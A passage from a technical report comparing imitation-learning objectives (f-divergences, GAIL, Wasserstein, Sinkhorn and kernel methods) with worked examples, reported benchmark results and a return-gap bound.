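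The standard remedy is to add an absorbing state, which a run enters when it ends and never leaves, and let the critic score it like any other state. This restores the original example, with s2 as the absorbing state. Even if D is as high as 0.2 at (s0, a2) and s2, taking a2 now returns 10 × log 0.2 = −16.1, compared with −5.9 for a1.

Orsini and colleagues measured the size of the confound. In five of their ten tasks, runs can end early and longer runs go with better behaviour. On these tasks, the reward −log(1−D) did much better than the others when there was no absorbing state, but the advantage vanished once they added one. Much of its apparent success at imitation therefore came from rewarding the learner for staying upright. Blondé and colleagues saw a similar effect on Hopper with a discriminator loss that treats the learner's pairs as unlabelled. The return stalled at about 1,000,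 roughly what the task gives for staying upright for 1,000 steps, while the expert's return was 4,112.

Chirra and colleagues fixed the length of runs for the simulated robots but not for MinAtar, where a fixed length hurt performance badly. On the MinAtar games, formulas that gave mostly negative rewards did poorly, probably because they encouraged the learner to end the game. Both formulas in the table above give positive rewards, so comparing them largely avoids this problem, but part of each score may still come from rewarding survival.

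## How f-divergence objectives differ and where they meet

Most of the experiments above trained a classifier on a logarithmic loss, so their objective approximates an f-divergence and not an IPM. An f-divergence depends on the ratio between the two distributions at each state-action pair. If P is the expert's occupancy measure and Q the learner's, then

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(s,a) · f( P(s,a)/Q(s,a) )

where the sum runs over all pairs and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. When P and Q are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Convexity keeps it from ever being negative.

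In the three-state example the ratio takes only two values. It is 1.25 at (s0, a1) and s1, where the learner spends 0.8 of its discounted time, and 0 at (s0, a2) and s2, where it spends the other 0.2. Every f-divergence from the expert to the learner is therefore 0.8 f(1.25) + 0.2 f(0). With natural logarithms, so that the units are nats:

| Divergence | f(u) | f(1.25) | f(0) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
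| KL from expert to learner | u log u | 0.279 | 0 | 0.223 |
| KL from learner to expert | −log u | −0.223 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | 0.007 | 0.347 | 0.075 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

KL(learner ‖ expert) is infinite because the learner visits state-action pairs that the expert never visits. KL(expert ‖ learner) is finite because the learner visits every pair the expert does. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.33 here using the finite KL, and this in turn bounds the return gap.

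This calculation does not use the distance d between s1 and s2. Reducing d from 1 to 0.1 cuts the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.20 to 0.038 but leaves all four values in the table unchanged. Ignoring d is an advantage in this task but a drawback for the robot arm that stops a millimetre from the expert's point.

### The variational form

During training, we have samples from the two occupancy measures but no formula for their ratio. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) avoids needing the ratio by rewriting the divergence as a difference of averages.

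A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope t has height tu − f*(t) at the point u, where

f*(t) = sup over u of { tu − f(u) }

is the convex conjugate of f. So f(u) is the largest value of tu − f*(t) over all slopes t. Now choose a slope T(s,a) for each state-action pair, set u = P/Q, multiply by Q and sum. The factor Q cancels in the first term, which leaves

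D_f(P‖Q) = sup over T of { E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] }

The best T at each pair is the slope of f at the true ratio, f′(P/Q). Any other T gives a lower bound.

For KL from expert to learner, f*(t) = e^(t−1) and the best critic is T = 1 + log(P/Q). In the example, T is 1.223 at the two pairs the expert visits and tends to minus infinity at the other two. The average of T under the expert is 1.223, and the average of e^(T−1) under the learner is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The difference is 0.223, as in the table.

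### What the conjugate does

An IPM has the same variational form as an f-divergence, with T in place of f*(T). Because f(1) = 0, f*(t) is never smaller than t, so the difference f*(t) − t acts as a penalty on the critic. For KL this penalty is e^(t−1) − t, which is zero at t = 1 and grows exponentially above it. The penalty is why an f-divergence can be finite even when the critic can be any function, while an IPM over all functions is infinite whenever the two distributions differ. Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe the IPM formula as the special case in which f is 0 at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else, since the conjugate of that function is t.

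The penalty also changes what the critic learns. The critic for an f-divergence estimates a density ratio, so in the example it has the same value at (s0, a1) and s1, where the ratio is 1.25. The best MMD critic with the identity kernel is proportional to the difference in occupancy, so it is nine times as large at s1 as at (s0, a1). A Wasserstein critic does not reveal the ratio either. *Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs* (Song and Ermon, 2019) counts this as a limitation because importance sampling and some forms of inverse reinforcement learning need the ratio.

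Density ratios cause trouble where the two distributions do not overlap. For example, consider the KL from learner to expert, which swaps the roles of P and Q in the formula. The expert never visits (s0, a2) or s2, so the penalty on T is zero there, and each extra unit of T at those pairs raises the value by 0.2. The value therefore depends mostly on the cap placed on T, and is 0.82 with a cap of 5 and 1.82 with a cap of 10.

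JS saturates at log 2 ≈ 0.693 when two distributions don't overlap. For the robot arm, JS is log 2 and KL is infinite in both directions, however close the learner stops to the expert's point. Two finite batches of continuous data also share no points, so JS between them is log 2 even if they come from the same distribution.

Papers define f-divergences differently when P has mass where Q has none. Sriperumbudur and colleagues set every f-divergence to infinity in that case, which would make JS infinite for the arm. The value of 0.693 uses a definition in terms of densities, which keeps JS finite.

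### Total variation, the one overlap

Total variation is both an f-divergence and an IPM. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, up to a scale factor, it is the only non-trivial measure in both families. The trivial cases come from the class of constant critics and the class of all critics.

The proof relies on symmetry and the triangle inequality, which every IPM satisfies. An f-divergence satisfies both only if f consists of two straight lines that meet at u = 1. The divergence is then a multiple of the summed absolute difference between P and Q, which is also an IPM whose critics are all functions with values in a fixed range. KL is not symmetric, and JS violates the triangle inequality, although JS is symmetric and its square root satisfies the inequality.

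General facts about f-divergences do not carry over to IPMs, or vice versa. Wasserstein-1 is a different kind of measure from JS, and no choice of f produces it.

### GAIL and its cost regulariser

Ho and Ermon reached their method from inverse reinforcement learning, and their derivation puts both families in one frame. They look for a cost function c (a negative reward) under which the expert does better than any other policy, less a penalty ψ(c):

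max over c of { min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_E[c] − ψ(c) }

Here E_π and E_E are averages under the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, and H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. Ho and Ermon proved that training a policy on the resulting cost, with the same entropy bonus, yields the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρπ − ρE) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = sup over c of { Σ c·x − ψ(c) }

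The penalty on cost functions therefore fixes the distance between the occupancy measures.

With an indicator penalty, which is 0 for costs in some class C and infinite outside it, ψ* is the largest value of E_π[c] − E_E[c] over C. This is an IPM whenever C contains the negative of each of its members. Abbeel and Ng's linear critics are one such class.

GAIL uses a softer penalty. It allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and charges the expert's average of −c − log(1 − e^c). Inside ψ* this gives

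E_π[c] − E_E[c] + E_E[c] + E_E[log(1 − e^c)]

The two middle terms cancel. Writing c = log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, leaves

E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier in which D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. GAIL trains D to maximize this quantity and trains π to minimize this quantity minus λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. As in a GAN, the best classifier is ρE/(ρE + ρπ), and with it the log-likelihood equals twice the JS divergence minus log 4. (Ho and Ermon give the label 1 to the learner's pairs, while this report gives it to the expert's. They also define JS without the weights of ½, so their JS is twice the value in the table.) In the example, the best classifier's average loss is 0.618, against 0.693 for guessing, and the gap of 0.075 is the JS divergence.

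The penalty on an expert pair is smallest at c = −log 2, where D = ½, and goes to infinity as D approaches 0. A cost function can therefore take any shape, but one that labels an expert pair as the learner's incurs a large penalty. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) extended the construction to every f-divergence. Its penalty, the average of f*(c) − c over expert pairs, produces the same cancellation and leaves the variational form.

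GAIL therefore does not end with a usable reward function. *f-IRL* (2020) notes that the classifier predicts ½ everywhere once the learner matches the expert, so the reward is the same for all behaviour. An IPM critic does not give a usable reward either, because every critic in the class then has an objective value of zero and training does not favour any of them.

On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two older methods that use linear critics. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for the smallest datasets on four of the tasks. The linear column shows results for Abbeel and Ng's class of critics.

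| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Linear critics | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it used 75 million state-action pairs of environment interaction on Humanoid. It did worse than behavioral cloning on Reacher, a small arm task. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored −67, cloning scored −11, and a random policy scored −43. Adding an entropy bonus improved GAIL's score to −32.

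These results do not show that JS is a better objective than an IPM, because the two linear methods also differ from GAIL in their critics. On Hopper, the linear critics did as well as GAIL. GAIL's positive reward also favours staying upright, as Orsini and colleagues later measured.

### The direction of KL

Both directions of KL are zero only when the learner matches the expert exactly, so the choice between them matters when an exact match is impossible. Ke and colleagues give the example of an expert who steers around a tree, going left half the time and right the other half. A learner whose steering follows a normal distribution with a fixed spread cannot copy both habits, because that distribution has a single peak.

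Forward KL, from expert to learner, is very large if the learner almost never does something the expert does often, but it has no separate penalty for actions the expert never takes. Reverse KL, from learner to expert, heavily penalizes actions the expert never takes, but only lightly penalizes dropping one of the expert's usual actions. Suppose the expert steers around a tree, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, and the learner's policy can have only one peak. Forward KL puts the best peak between the two directions, so the car hits the tree, while reverse KL puts it on one side.

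Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem with one state and three actions. The expert picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. One available policy always picks a, another always picks b, and a third picks a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. With ε = 0.3 the divergences are:

| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.216 |
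| a 30%, b 30%, c 40% | 0.511 | ∞ | 0.164 |

Forward KL and JS are both lower for the policy that picks c 40% of the time. For JS this depends on ε. The two policies tie at ε = 0.25, and below that JS is lower for the policy that always picks a. Ke and colleagues computed the exact divergences for every available policy, both in this example and on a 3-by-3 grid with an undesirable centre square. In both, minimizing reverse KL gave one of the expert's habits, while minimizing forward KL or JS gave a compromise that the expert would avoid. Training with policy gradients gave the same pattern.

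Ke and colleagues' tests on simulated robots are less informative about the direction of KL. Each expert was a trained policy with one way of doing the task, so choosing forward or reverse KL could make little difference. Training also stalled until they mixed the true reward, which an imitation learner would not have, into the learner's objective with a weight of 0.2. With that change, reverse KL beat GAIL on three of six tasks and roughly tied on the others.

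*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often recommend reverse KL because averaging between the expert's habits can be dangerous. This advice suits tasks where any one of those habits is good enough, but it would be poor for tasks where variety matters, such as a game in which a predictable player loses.

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether the direction of KL also explains why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL too, but only between action probabilities. The full forward KL splits into two parts:

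KL(ρE‖ρπ) = KL between the state distributions + average KL between the action probabilities in the expert's states

In the three-state example, the two parts are 0.201 and 0.022. Cloning minimizes only the second, which is about a tenth of the total. The time the learner spends in s2 counts toward the first.

To separate the two explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning with AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method that they showed to minimise reverse KL) and FAIRL, their forward-KL variant. They trained each method on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three random seeds. On HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Results on the other robots were similar, and with 32 demonstrations both adversarial methods came close to DAgger, which can ask the expert about new states. They concluded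 that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the gain over cloning. They could not determine whether reverse KL is better, because the experts did not have several distinct ways of doing the task.

The conclusion about states is plausible, but FAIRL is an unreliable stand-in for forward KL. AIRL's reward is the classifier's logit, log(P/Q). FAIRL's is −(P/Q) log(P/Q), whose average under the learner is minus the forward KL. The policy step treats both rewards as fixed, though they change with the policy. The part of the gradient this neglects sums to zero for AIRL but not for FAIRL. In the three-state example, an exact classifier gives FAIRL rewards of −0.28 at the pairs the expert visits and 0 at the others, so the first policy step moves towards a2, away from the expert.

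The variational form suggests a simpler reward for forward KL, P/Q. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected it because its average under the learner is 1 for every policy. But the reward still varies between state-action pairs, from 1.25 at s1 to 0 at s2, and a policy step with the classifier held fixed would move towards a1. The gradient penalty and a separate search over settings for each task and dataset size probably contributed to FAIRL's good scores. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found FAIRL harder to tune than AIRL.

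### Restricted classifiers and measures in between

The exact values above assume that the critic can be any function. A real classifier is a network of limited size, often with clipped logits or a gradient penalty, so training against it minimises neither the exact JS divergence nor the exact KL divergence. If the classifier's logits in the example must lie between −1 and 1, its highest possible estimate of the JS divergence is 0.044, while the exact value is 0.075.

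Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2020), in *(f,Γ)-Divergences*, study such restricted measures in general. (Γ is their symbol for the critic class.) For KL from expert to learner, theirs is

sup over g in F of { E_P[g] − log E_Q[e^g] }

If g is unrestricted, this equals the KL divergence. For other choices of f, an optimisation over one extra constant replaces the logarithm. Restricting g to a function class gives a value that is at most the f-divergence, because the supremum runs over fewer functions, and at most the IPM over the same class, because the penalty can only lower the objective.

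If the class is convex and satisfies some technical conditions, the value also equals the minimum, over intermediate distributions, of the f-divergence between the intermediate distribution and Q plus the IPM between the intermediate distribution and P. The f-divergence measures how much Q is reweighted to get the intermediate distribution, and the IPM measures how far that distribution must then be moved to reach P. In the example with 1-Lipschitz critics and all distances equal to 1, the best intermediate distribution raises the share of time on the expert's two pairs from 0.80 to 0.916, which contributes 0.051. Moving the remaining 0.084 contributes another 0.084, for a total of 0.135. This is below both the KL of 0.223 and the Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.20.

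The combined measure keeps two properties of the IPM. It depends on the geometry, falling from 0.135 to 0.031 when s1 and s2 are 0.1 apart. It is also finite where KL is infinite. From learner to expert, it is 0.20 with d = 1 and 0.038 with d = 0.1, the same as Wasserstein-1.

Scaling the critic class brings the measure closer to one family or the other. If the critics may have slopes up to L and all distances are 1, its value in the example is −log(0.8 + 0.2e^(−L)). As L grows, this approaches the KL of 0.223, and at L = 5 it is 0.2215. As L shrinks towards 0, the value divided by L approaches the Wasserstein-1 distance, and at L = 0.1 it is 0.192. Birrell and colleagues proved both limits for a broad set of f-divergences and critic classes. A slope limit on a classifier, which the previous section treated as a way to stabilise training, therefore also changes which family the objective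 resembles.

Song and Ermon reach the same formula for KL by attaching a weight to each of the learner's samples. Fixing every weight at 1 gives the Wasserstein GAN objective, and allowing any non-negative weights gives the f-divergence objective. Song and Ermon use a constraint between these two, requiring the weights to average 1, as true density ratios do. For KL, the best weights are then proportional to e^g. In the example, they are 1.14 at the expert's pairs and 0.42 at the others, between 1 and the true ratios of 1.25 and 0.

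Both groups tested their measures on GANs. Song and Ermon's version beat the corresponding Wasserstein GANs on several benchmarks, including image generation, and supplied density ratios. Birrell and colleagues found that raising the learning rate eventually made a Wasserstein GAN collapse but had comparatively little effect on theirs. They conjecture that the surcharge stabilizes training by making the objective strictly concave in the critic. This gain in stability may not carry over to imitation, because the critic's gradient trains a GAN's generator directly, whereas a policy receives the critic's output only as a reward for reinforcement learning.

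## Wasserstein and kernel objectives for imitation

The Wasserstein-1 distance accounts for how far apart state-action pairs are, which f-divergences do not. There are two ways to build a training objective from it. The dual method trains a 1-Lipschitz critic and uses its output as the reward. The primal method computes a transport plan between the learner's pairs and the expert's, and gives the policy a higher reward when the plan moves its pairs a shorter distance. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, both formulations have the same optimal value, but in practice each only approximates it, with different kinds of error.

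### The dual route: training a Lipschitz critic

The dual route is the usual alternation between critic and policy, with a limit on the critic's slope. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built a version called WAIL. Instead of penalising the gradient, they compare the critic's values at an expert pair y and a learner pair x, and subtract from its objective

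(1/4ε) · max(0, f(y) − f(x) − D(x,y))²

averaged over all such pairs. D is the ground metric, the distance between individual state-action pairs. The charge is zero while f obeys the Lipschitz condition, and a smaller ε makes it stricter. Because D appears in the formula, the designer can use any ground metric. A gradient penalty has no D in it. It limits the Euclidean length of the gradient, and so assumes Euclidean distance whether or not the designer meant to.

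In the three-state example with all distances equal to 1, the best critic under this penalty scores the expert's two pairs 1 + 2ε higher than the other two, and the penalised objective is 0.20 × (1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the objective is 0.22, which is 10% more than the true distance of 0.20.

Xiao and colleagues tested WAIL on nine control tasks with plain Euclidean distance as the ground metric. With one expert run, subsampled to about 50 state-action pairs, WAIL came close to the expert on all nine, including Humanoid, whose states have 376 dimensions. On Reacher, GAIL needed more than 80 runs. WAIL's score on Humanoid dropped when they added more demonstrations, which they tentatively attributed to variation in the expert.

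The WAIL paper describes no slope limit on the GAIL discriminator, so its comparison with GAIL changes both the objective and the slope limit. Orsini and colleagues later found that slope limits also helped an ordinary classifier on Humanoid, so some of WAIL's advantage may come from the limit rather than the Wasserstein distance. The convergence theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the policy's steps shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Such a policy always settles somewhere, but it can settle before it reaches the expert.

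### The primal route: paying by transport cost

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, removed the critic altogether. An exact transport plan requires the learner's whole run, so its costs arrive only at the end of an episode. Their method, PWIL, builds a cheaper plan as the run unfolds:

1. At the start of a run, give each of the D expert pairs a weight of 1/D.
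2. At each of the run's T steps, give the learner's new pair a weight of 1/T and move that weight to the nearest expert pair with room left. If the pair fills up, remove it and send the rest to the next nearest.
3. Add up weight times distance to get the step's cost c, and pay the policy 5 · exp(−5Tc/√n), where n is the number of state and action dimensions together.

The plan is greedy, so its average distance can be larger than the best plan's. Suppose the expert visits positions 0 and 3 on a line, and the learner visits 2 and then 5. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3 and then has to match 5 with 0, for an average distance of 3. The best plan matches 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for an average of 2. The greedy average is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of pairs. In Dadashi and colleagues' experiments, the bound stayed close to the exact distance.

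Limiting how much of the learner's behavior can be matched to each expert pair keeps it from collecting the full reward by finding one pair and staying there. When Dadashi and colleagues removed this limit, returns fell significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The drawback is that the reward depends on the run so far, so the same pair can earn a high reward early in a run and a low one later.

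PWIL was compared with DAC, a GAIL-like algorithm that reuses data from old runs. With up to 11 demonstrations, each thinned to one step in 20, PWIL outperformed DAC on four of six simulated robots, matched it on Walker2d and did worse on Reacher. DAC learned faster on three of the six. On Humanoid, PWIL scored over 7,000 from a single demonstration, a score at which the robot runs, while DAC did poorly even after an extensive search over its settings. PWIL also started with expert pairs in its memory, labelled with the maximum reward. Leaving them out significantly lowered performance on Walker2d and Ant, so the transport reward alone doesn't explain PWIL's results.

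### Sinkhorn imitation

Computing an exact transport plan between two sets of N points takes on the order of N³ log N operations. Entropic regularisation reduces the computation by adding ε times a KL divergence to the transport objective, which favours plans that spread each point's weight over several destinations. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a table of exp(−D(x,y)/ε), then rescales the rows and columns in turn until their sums match the points' weights. Each pass takes on the order of N² operations.

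*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) presents a method called SIL. In each round, SIL collects complete learner runs and matches each with a randomly chosen expert run. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes a transport plan for each match, and each learner state-action pair receives the negative of its share of the transport cost as its reward. SIL then uses these rewards to update the policy.

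The primal route does not need an adversary, but SIL uses one. Its ground cost is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, and the network that produces the features is trained to maximize the Sinkhorn distance. Papagiannis and Li found the adversary necessary because, with a fixed cosine cost on the raw states and actions, training was more stable but the learner performed badly on all five robots.

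With the learned cost, SIL did about as well as GAIL and AIRL. Its best result was on Humanoid with 16 demonstrations, where it returned 6,380 against AIRL's 4,396 and GAIL's 496. With 32 demonstrations, GAIL did better, returning 6,253 against SIL's 5,593. SIL's figures are biased upward because they are the best of up to 18 combinations of learning rate and feature size per experiment.

Papagiannis and Li also measured every trained policy's Sinkhorn distance from the expert, using the fixed cosine cost, and suggested that this can be a more reliable yardstick than return. Some of their own numbers point the other way:

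| Task and demonstrations | Method | Sinkhorn distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | SIL, learned cost | 0.073 | 3,377 |
| Hopper, 2 | SIL, fixed cost | 0.036 | 265 |
| Humanoid, 8 | SIL, learned cost | 0.379 | 4,456 |
| Humanoid, 8 | Behavioural cloning | 0.336 | 1,462 |

In both cases the policy that is closer to the expert earns far less. The 0.036 may be a fluke or a misprint, since the same setup gave 0.552 and 0.777 with more demonstrations. But such a result is possible. For example, the cosine cost between a vector and twice that vector is zero, so a learner can differ greatly from the expert and still have zero cost.

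The smoothing can give the wrong policy a lower cost than a perfect copy of the expert. If ε is very large, the plan no longer depends on distance and splits each learner pair across all the expert pairs in proportion to their weights. Suppose the expert in the three-state example takes a1 only 80% of the time, and all distances between different pairs are 1. A perfect copy then has a cost of 0.442, and a learner that always takes a1 has a cost of 0.344. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost against itself, which makes the value for a perfect copy zero. SIL minimises the uncorrected distance, though the bias shrinks as ε decreases.

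### Kernel objectives

With the correction, the fully smoothed value for the usual expert and learner is 0.344 − (0.18 + 0.442)/2 = 0.033. This is half the squared MMD of 0.0656 found earlier with the identity kernel, because the Sinkhorn divergence tends to half the squared MMD for the kernel −D as ε grows. The Wasserstein and kernel objectives are therefore the limits of the Sinkhorn divergence at small and large ε.

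An MMD objective needs neither a trained critic nor a plan. Its best critic is the difference between the two mean embeddings, so up to a scale factor the reward for a pair x is

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the expert's pairs) − (average similarity of x to the learner's pairs)

The MMD can be computed from the two batches alone. Chen and colleagues instead train a kernel critic with a quadratic penalty. If Δ is the difference between the batches' average features and μ is the strength of the penalty, the best critic's score is ‖Δ‖²/(2μ), a multiple of the squared MMD, unless the bound on the critic's weights prevents it from reaching that score.

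*Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) introduced generative moment matching imitation learning. Dadashi and colleagues point out that this method requires complete runs from the current policy, and for that reason they consider it much less sample-efficient than PWIL, their competing method. They tried a version that reuses old runs but could not get it to work.

Choosing the kernel is also difficult. The identity kernel is useless for continuous states, since two samples almost never coincide. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. With σ = 1 cm, the MMD is about 0.10 for the robot arm that stops a millimetre from the expert's point. At 10 cm from that point it is 1.41, its maximum, and at 20 cm it is still 1.41. An arm that far off gets almost no signal about which way to move,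 while the Wasserstein-1 distance keeps growing in proportion to the arm's distance from the point. Raising σ helps the distant arm but makes small errors harder to detect.

### Why the ground metric matters

Every objective in this section depends on a choice of which pairs count as close. The usual choice is Euclidean distance between raw states, which can go wrong in several ways.

A robot's state mixes joint angles, positions and velocities, and whichever has the largest numbers dominates an unscaled distance. PWIL therefore divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. When Dadashi and colleagues used the unscaled distance instead, performance dropped significantly on every robot but Hopper.

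Another problem is that nearby states can lead to very different places. Two points on either side of a thin wall may be 20 cm apart on the map but a long walk apart in the maze. A Euclidean critic gives a learner on the wrong side a nearly perfect score. The three-state example has the same problem when d is 0.1, because no run gets from s2 to s1.

Pixel differences between camera images mean very little, so Dadashi and colleagues learned a distance from video for a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. They trained a network to line up matching moments in 25 human demonstrations, then measured distance between its outputs. With this metric, the learner consistently opened the door.

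*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* argues for the primal route because a transport plan can use any cost function. It also warns that a plan between two runs ignores the order of states within each run. If the cost compares only individual states, a learner that drives around a circular track in the wrong direction matches the expert perfectly. Possible remedies are to compare pairs of consecutive states or to allow matches only between similar times in the two runs.

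### Learning the metric from other data

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dual formulation but measures distance in a different space. The method, LWAIL, uses expert states without the actions.

It begins with 10,000 state transitions from random behaviour, 1% of the practice that follows. A method called the intention-conditioned value function uses them to estimate V(s, s₊, z), the discounted number of times that a policy starting from s and heading for goal z would visit state s₊. The estimate has the form φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊), where φ and ψ turn states into vectors and T turns a goal into a matrix. Only φ is kept. Two states with the same φ have the same estimated future visits for every goal, so states on either side of a wall should have φ vectors that are far apart.

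The rest of the method is close to standard. The critic compares pairs of consecutive states, with φ applied to each, and is trained with a gradient penalty. It first trains against a random policy. The policy then trains for a million steps, with the critic's output, squashed to between 0 and 1, as its reward. Euclidean distance is now measured between φ vectors instead of raw states.

Yang and colleagues tested LWAIL on four simulated robots using a single expert run. The scores below are averages over five training runs, and the expert scores between 88 and 117 depending on the robot. WDAIL is an earlier Wasserstein method with a neural critic, and DIFO was the strongest of the competing methods that use only states.

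| Method | Sees expert actions | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | No | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without φ | No | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | No | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| WDAIL | Yes | 107.7 | 38.3 | 126.1 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| PWIL | Yes | 78.9 | 20.8 | 84.0 | 105.6 | 72.3 |
| GAIL | Yes | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |

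LWAIL has the best average of the 15 methods compared, but it ranks first only on HalfCheetah. The million-step limit probably contributes a lot to GAIL's near-zero scores, since its original experiments used far more steps.

The learned space made a large difference on Walker2d and Ant but almost none on Hopper. It mattered more in mazes. In a medium-sized maze with the usual starting positions, LWAIL scored 145 with φ and 118 without it. When Yang and colleagues added a little noise to the starting position, the scores were 143 and −17. On a harder task, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, LWAIL scored 34.8 with φ and 0.03 without it. WDAIL scored 31.0 on the same task, and SMODICE, a method based on f-divergences, beat both with 44.4.

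If φ helped because it provides a better ground metric, I would expect it to help other Wasserstein methods as well. But giving φ to WDAIL lowered its average from 89.9 to 53.0, and its score on Ant from 87.6 to 3.4. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that φ suits their own training setup best. That may be right, but then the gain comes from combining φ with that setup, not simply from a truer distance. Their theorem doesn't settle the question either. It shows that, in nearly deterministic environments, the share of time a policy spends on a transition is roughly a weighted sum of the entries of φ, which doesn't establish anything about Euclidean distances between φ vectors.

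### Does a penalised critic measure Wasserstein distance?

All the dual methods assume that a network with a slope penalty estimates the Wasserstein distance fairly well. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested this assumption on GANs, where the practice began.

They took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs and used linear programming to compute the exact Wasserstein distance between them, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, whereas ordinary GAN training updates the critic at most ten times between generator updates. They divided each estimate by the largest slope they observed, to correct for critics that were too steep. The estimates were still only about a tenth of the exact distance across a range of penalty strengths, learning rates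 and architectures. High dimension doesn't fully explain the gap, because when they trained a GAN on points from eight clusters in the plane, the true distance at the end of training was 6.9 times the critic's estimate.

Stanczuk and colleagues also found that a different way of training the critic tracked the distance between batches of face photographs very accurately, yet the GAN it trained produced blurry faces. Under the pixel metric, a batch that repeats the average face is closer to a random batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces is. Error from small batches is part of the cause. But the faces stayed blurry when they switched to a heavily smoothed Sinkhorn divergence, which needs far fewer samples, so they blame the pixel metric. They argue that Wasserstein GANs work because the penalty keeps the critic smooth. In their tests, an ordinary GAN also improved when it had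 a 1-Lipschitz discriminator.

I think the first finding carries over to imitation, since the critics and penalties are of the same kind. It is less damaging than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. A critic that was one tenth of the ideal one everywhere would still favor the same policy. In the three-state example, its estimate would be 0.02 instead of 0.20, and a1 would still beat a2. However, nobody has shown that real critics are wrong by a constant factor, and an estimate that is ten times too low could just as well come from a critic of the wrong shape.

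The second finding depends on the metric. PWIL, which compares robot states rather than pixels, is a partial counterexample. It minimises an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance that stays close to the exact value, and it imitates well. Using an exact solver, Dadashi and colleagues found PWIL nearer to the expert than DAC on four of six robots. But that was with rescaled coordinates, and PWIL did much worse with raw ones. Yang and colleagues accept the criticism of the Euclidean metric and cite it as a reason for LWAIL, which still uses a penalised critic.

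Most "Wasserstein" imitation with a neural critic minimises a neural network distance, with a penalty that favours small gradients. The size of the network, the strength of the penalty and the number of critic steps all affect which differences this distance detects. The scaling of the input matters too. Doubling one coordinate of the state before it enters the network lets a 1-Lipschitz critic vary twice as fast along that coordinate, so normalising the observations is also a choice of ground metric.

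## What a small distance guarantees about performance

Whichever distance the learner minimizes, the designer wants a high return under an unspecified reward. A short inequality relates the distance to the return.

### The return-gap inequality

The IPM between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, ρE and ρL, is the largest return gap that any reward in the critic class F would produce, divided by the effective horizon. If the true reward r belongs to F, then

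return gap ≤ d(ρE, ρL) / (1−γ)

The reward can fall outside F for a trivial reason, such as being larger than the critics are allowed to be. In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues therefore assume only that r is a weighted sum of critics plus a constant, r = c₀ + c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved for the averages of such a function then gives

return gap ≤ ‖r‖ · d(ρE, ρL) / (1−γ)

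Here ‖r‖ is the smallest total weight |c₁| + … + |cₙ| that can produce r. Xu and colleagues call it the compatible coefficient.

In the three-state example, let F contain the zero function and two critics that equal ½ and −½ in s1 and 0 elsewhere. The distance is ½ × 0.18 = 0.09. The true reward is twice the first critic, so the coefficient is 2 and the bound is 2 × 0.09 × 10 = 1.8, which equals the return gap. Halving the critics' values would halve the distance and double the coefficient, leaving the bound unchanged, so bounds, unlike distances, can be compared across classes.

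| Critic class | Distance | Coefficient | Bound on the return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and ±½ on s1 | 0.09 | 2 | 1.8 |
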